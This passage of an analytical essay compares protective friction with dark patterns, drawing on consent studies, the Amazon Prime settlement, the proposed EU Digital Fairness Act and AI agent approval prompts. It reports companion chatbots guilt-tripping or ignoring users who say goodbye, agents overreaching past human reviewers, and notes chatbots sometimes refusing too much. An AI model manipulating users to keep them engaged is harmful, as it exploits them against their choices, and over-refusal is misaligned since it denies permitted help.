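No published study appears to have measured the effects of the reminders in either state's law after weeks of exposure, though such a study would not be hard to run. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. Chatting had no overall effect on loneliness or on people's relationships, and four weeks after the trial the word games had proved more habit-forming. Researchers could repeat the trial with everyone chatting daily and randomly assign people to see no reminder, a statement that the companion is an AI, or a suggestion to take a break. The last two need separate tests because California's message combines them. Researchers should record loneliness, time with the chatbot and contact with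 other people, and report the loneliest participants' results separately, because an average could hide harm to them.

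## When does a protective prompt become a dark pattern?

A companion chatbot that suggests a break and one that pleads with its user to stay both try to change what the user does next. Protective prompts and dark patterns can also use the same methods. Chrome's redesigned SSL warning made the safe choice a bright button and hid the option to proceed. A shop could use the same layout to stop customers from canceling a subscription.

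The designer Harry Brignull coined the term "dark pattern" in 2010 for interfaces that trick people into doing things they didn't intend. The review *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* (2021) covers a paper by Conti and Sobiesk that appeared before the term became popular. *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2021) defines dark patterns as interfaces whose designers knowingly confuse users, make it hard for them to express their real preferences, or manipulate them into certain actions.

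Sludge is needless effort required to get something done. The economist Richard Thaler popularized the word in 2018, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein later wrote a book about it. A benefits form that requires the same address three times is sludge even if nobody meant any harm. If a company adds screens to a cancellation process so that customers give up, those screens are both sludge and a dark pattern.

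Official definitions put less weight on intent. The EU's Digital Services Act describes practices that impair people's choices "either on purpose or in effect," as quoted by the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025). A European Commission working paper uses a broader definition, which according to A&L Goodbody's *Digital Fairness Act* covers commercial designs that can lead consumers to take "decisions they would not have taken otherwise." Read literally, that would include any good safety warning in a shopping agent, since a good warning changes some decisions.

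### How much the layout changes the answer

Luguri and Strahilevitz measured the effect of dark patterns by trying to sell people a data protection plan at the end of a survey. The survey's questions about privacy were a decoy, as Deceptive Design's *How deceptive patterns can be more harmful when combined* explains. Participants believed that their own money was at stake.

One group could accept or decline without extra steps. A second group saw a mild dark pattern, which recommended accepting and made people click through more screens to decline. A third group saw an aggressive version, which added screens about identity theft, each with a ten-second wait, and then asked whether people were sure they wanted to decline. According to slides by Strahilevitz (2022), 11 percent of the first group accepted, compared with 26 percent of the second and 42 percent of the third.

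If the first group's sign-up rate reflects what people wanted, about three-quarters of the sign-ups under the aggressive design were caused by the design. Some people quit the survey instead of answering. Counting them as refusals lowers the last two figures to 25 and 37 percent, which implies that roughly one in eight people shown the aggressive design quit.

The aggressive design used a delay, information about identity theft and a final confirmation. All three are standard forms of protective friction, and identity theft is a real danger. It was a dark pattern because the extra effort fell only on people who declined and steered them toward a plan that Luguri and Strahilevitz call dubious. They found that the aggressive design annoyed people but the mild one did not, so a company can't rely on complaints to reveal a dark pattern. Less educated people were more susceptible to the mild version.

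Moving a single button on a cookie banner can have a large effect on consent. For *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues gave 40 people a browser extension that displayed different consent notices as they browsed. Moving the button for refusing all cookies off the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Showing more detailed choices on that screen lowered consent by 8 to 20 points. It made no difference whether the notice was a small banner or blocked the whole page. Each person saw several designs, which strengthens the comparison despite the small sample.

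A similar change in an AI agent could do more damage and be harder to see in the data. Claude Code's users already approve 97 percent of individual requests, so hiding "deny" could raise the approval rate by at most three points. But the 3 percent of requests that users deny include every harmful action they now stop.

### Amazon's cancellation process

The largest American case about this kind of design concerned Amazon Prime, a paid membership that includes free shipping. In June 2023, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, sued Amazon, alleging that it enrolled people without their consent and made it hard to leave. To decline Prime, some shoppers had to press a button that read "No, I don't want Free Shipping" (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). Amazon internally called the cancellation process "Iliad," after Homer's epic about a long war. According to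 the FTC's complaint, the process involved four pages, six clicks and fifteen options.

The trial began on September 22, 2025, and the parties settled on its fourth day, according to Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon Over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025). Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion for customers. It must also disclose Prime's terms clearly and, according to JURIST's *FTC settles Amazon Prime deceptive practices suit for $2.5B* (2025), simplify cancellation. The company maintains that it has "always followed the law," in a statement quoted in Smith's *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion, one of the largest FTC settlements* (2025). Because the case settled, the jury never decided whether the cancellation process was illegal.

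One confirmation screen would protect customers from canceling by mistake and losing benefits they value, which is the harm Amazon could have cited to defend the friction. Anyone who regretted canceling could rejoin the next day. The FTC also alleged that Amazon's leaders slowed or rejected changes that would have made canceling easier because they would have cost the company money. If so, Amazon knew the friction was deterring cancellations and kept it for the revenue.

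### What European law covers

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act bans manipulative interfaces, but only on online platforms, which distribute their users' content to the public. A private conversation with a chatbot probably falls outside that definition. The article also excludes practices already covered by the EU's data protection law or its 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices.

That directive applies to chatbots sold to consumers, and the Commission's guidance confirms that it covers dark patterns, as the law firm William Fry notes. But regulators usually have to show that each design is unfair. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that these complex legal assessments have done little to stop dark patterns from spreading.

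On November 11, 2026, the Commission proposed replacing the directive with a regulation, the Digital Fairness Act. Article 10 would forbid traders to run online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers or otherwise materially distort their economic behavior. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out that this closes the gap in the Digital Services Act. In some cross-border cases, the Commission could impose fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover.

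The proposal also lists ten dark patterns that would always be illegal. Domínguez de Olazábal mentions fake notifications, deliberately complicated ways to refuse, and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, adds pre-ticked extras. The Commission could extend the list without a new law. None of this is in force, since the Parliament and the national governments have yet to take positions. The rules would apply 12 months after the final act enters into force.

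The ban on repeated requests could cause problems for safety teams. If a user has chosen to approve every command, an agent that asks them each week to stop is nagging. But a company that asks users each month to reconsider letting the agent run everything is also repeatedly trying to reverse their decision, though this may be good for them. Whether the law would treat these reminders differently may depend on its final wording and on whether they reflect a new or growing risk.

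The proposal also covers agents that make contracts for consumers. Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, reports that at first use, the consumer would have to choose whether to confirm every contract, only some kinds, or none, and could change this choice later. Each approval request would have to show basic information, including the price and the seller's identity.

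An active choice is better than a default the user never noticed, but users make it before they know how the agent behaves. When Yan's participants set similar rules, they mostly chose "ask" and then approved most of the overreach. A consumer who picks "confirm every contract" could end up with a long record of approvals and little protection.

### Dark patterns in AI products

An agent's permission request would resemble a bad cookie banner if it had a large "Always allow" button and hid the "deny" option in a menu. No published study appears to document an agent that does this. Buttons that stop future requests are well documented, though, including the ones in Codex and Claude Code described earlier. They can spare users pointless work, but creating a rule with one takes a single click, while finding and deleting that rule usually takes several.

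In August 2025, Anthropic began asking existing users of its consumer products whether it could train models on their chats. TechCrunch reported that the notice had a prominent "Accept" button for the new terms and, below it, a much smaller switch for training that was on by default. Users could agree with one click, but to refuse they had to notice the switch, turn it off and then accept the terms. They could change the setting later, but that wouldn't remove their chats from models Anthropic had already trained. The notice did at least put the choice on the first screen, which many cookie banners don't.

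The best evidence of outright manipulation comes from companion chatbots. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined how six popular apps answered users who said goodbye. In about four in ten cases, the chatbot used a manipulative tactic, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving, hinting at something they would miss, ignoring the goodbye, or role-playing holding them back.

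In experiments with US adults, such replies increased engagement after a goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed mostly out of curiosity or anger, and enjoyment did not explain the effect. Some of the tactics also made people more inclined to leave the app for good, so they may not benefit the apps in the long run. One of the six apps, which focused on well-being, used none of these tactics.

Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposed law would treat continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision," the kind of choice that consumer law protects. A farewell message that manipulates someone into chatting for another half hour could therefore break the law even if it sells nothing.

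Under Article 17, companies would also have to let users switch off features that encourage compulsive use, including some AI interactions. The Commission considered requiring companies to switch these features off by default, but rejected this partly to avoid disrupting business models. Among respondents to its consultation who supported EU action on addictive design, 58 percent preferred that users opt in. Domínguez de Olazábal objects that an off switch leaves the work to users and could repeat the failure of cookie banners. This concern is serious because the people who most need the switch may be the least likely to look for it. Sibony and colleagues point to a separate ban on interface designs that undermine these duties as one protection against obstructive settings.

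### Why companies ask too little and too much

Fewer interruptions let an agent do more work, which makes the product more attractive and earns more money where customers pay by usage. In OpenAI's example of 10,000 actions, manual approval would have stopped the agent 720 times. If users took two minutes on average to notice and answer each request, the agent would have been idle for 24 hours in total.

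More interruptions can also help the company, because each logged approval gives it a user to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone." Like the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame when it fails, even if they had little control over it.

A request that people can approve in half a second satisfies both incentives, because it barely slows the agent and still leaves a record of consent. A company that follows these incentives might therefore settle on frequent, vague requests with a large "approve" button, without anyone deciding to mislead users. Better requests, such as Hossain and colleagues' consequence summary, are less attractive to the company because people take longer to answer them.

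Changing who pays for mistakes would weaken companies' incentive to collect meaningless approvals. Lawmakers could follow the example of the EU's planned refunds for tricked bank customers, and give a user's approval of an agent's action little weight unless the company can show that its requests help users tell harmful actions from harmless ones. Companies might respond by making their agents refuse too much, as chatbots sometimes do.

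### When a click counts

Consent and oversight require different things from the person who clicks. To consent to an agent's purchase, a buyer needs to know what they are buying and the price, and must be able to refuse without an unreasonable penalty. They can consent to a foolish purchase. Oversight is harder because the reviewer has to notice when the system is wrong. A bank employee who reads every automated loan decision but can't recognize a bad one is not overseeing the system in any useful sense.

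Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Companies must also help these people stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an AI system's output.

The Act originally set August 2, 2026, as the start date for these duties. In May 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027, for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules. Most coding agents and shopping assistants are not high-risk under the Act, so their approval requests won't have to meet Article 14.

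Awareness of automation bias is too weak a standard for oversight. Anthropic's testers knew that someone was evaluating them, yet 86 percent approved a dangerous command. A training slide about automation bias would probably not have lowered that figure much. Article 14's requirement that people can "effectively" oversee a system is stricter, and a regulator could ask for evidence that it is met, such as the results of planted tests.

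The organization that uses the system shares the responsibility. The Act requires it to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An employee who must clear 400 cases a day and justify every rejection but no approvals lacks the time, and arguably the authority, to oversee the system. Requiring a justification only for rejections is also sludge, because it makes the safer answer harder to give.

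### Four tests

Protective friction and dark patterns can both use bright buttons, delays and repeated questions, so a company needs evidence beyond the screen. Four questions help tell them apart.

**Who benefits if people do what the design encourages?** Google gained little when a Chrome user turned back from a faulty website, whereas Amazon kept a paying member when someone gave up on canceling. A company's own gain isn't enough to make a prompt a dark pattern, since a bank that prevents fraud saves money for both itself and its customers. Other people can also benefit, as when a chatbot refuses to help with a weapon.

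**Do accepting and declining take equal effort?** Effort includes the clicks and time each option takes and how visible it is. Equal effort is a good default, but Chrome's warning fails this test, and so would any extra check before an agent deletes a database. Extra effort is easier to justify when it protects people from harm they can't undo, so a company has more reason to slow down a deletion than a cancellation, and more reason to slow down a switch to looser permissions than a switch back to stricter ones.

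**Is the stated risk real, and does the encouraged choice reduce it?** The identity theft screens warned of a real risk, but the choice they encouraged did not reduce it. A warning can also mislead people about their own situation by describing a real but very rare danger.

**Has the company measured a benefit to users?** It should randomly assign users to the design or a neutral version, then count the harm in each group that the friction is meant to prevent. If a cancellation page retains 20 percent of customers, that figure measures only a benefit to the company. Chrome's warning passes this test only in part, because Google couldn't tell how many attacks the warning prevented.

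A companion chatbot's guilt-laden farewell is clearly a dark pattern. The company gains the extra time in the app. Leaving takes more effort than staying, because the user has to resist an emotional appeal. The stated harm, that the chatbot will be lonely or hurt, is almost certainly not real, and the measured effect is that people stay out of curiosity or anger. If the user had just written about suicide and then said goodbye, asking whether they were safe and offering a crisis line would also delay their departure, but it would not be a dark pattern because the danger would be real.

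A one-time invitation to let an automated reviewer answer approval requests is much harder to classify. Anthropic has already made such a reviewer the default for many users. Another company might instead invite its existing users to turn one on, with a message that reads "Fewer interruptions, safer work" above a large "Turn on" button and a faint "Not now."

The company benefits because its agent works longer without stopping, but users also save time. The buttons fail the test of equal effort, which the company could easily fix by making them the same size, replacing "Not now" with "Keep asking me," and honoring that choice. The safety claim is harder to judge. Anthropic's reviewer caught far more planted dangerous commands than people did, but an early version of it missed most of the overreach in Ji and colleagues' ambiguous tasks.

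Whether the new setting is looser depends on what the user does now. Automated review adds protection for someone who clicks through every request or has a standing rule that allows almost any command. It may remove some protection for someone who reads each request and knows the servers their agent is cleaning up. The same message could therefore protect the first user and mislead the second.

The company could test the claim by sending the invitation to a random half of its users first, then comparing how often agents caused serious harm in the two groups. It should separate the results for users who had been reviewing carefully from those for users who had not. Until it has those results, it can truthfully promise fewer interruptions, but it should not promise "safer work."
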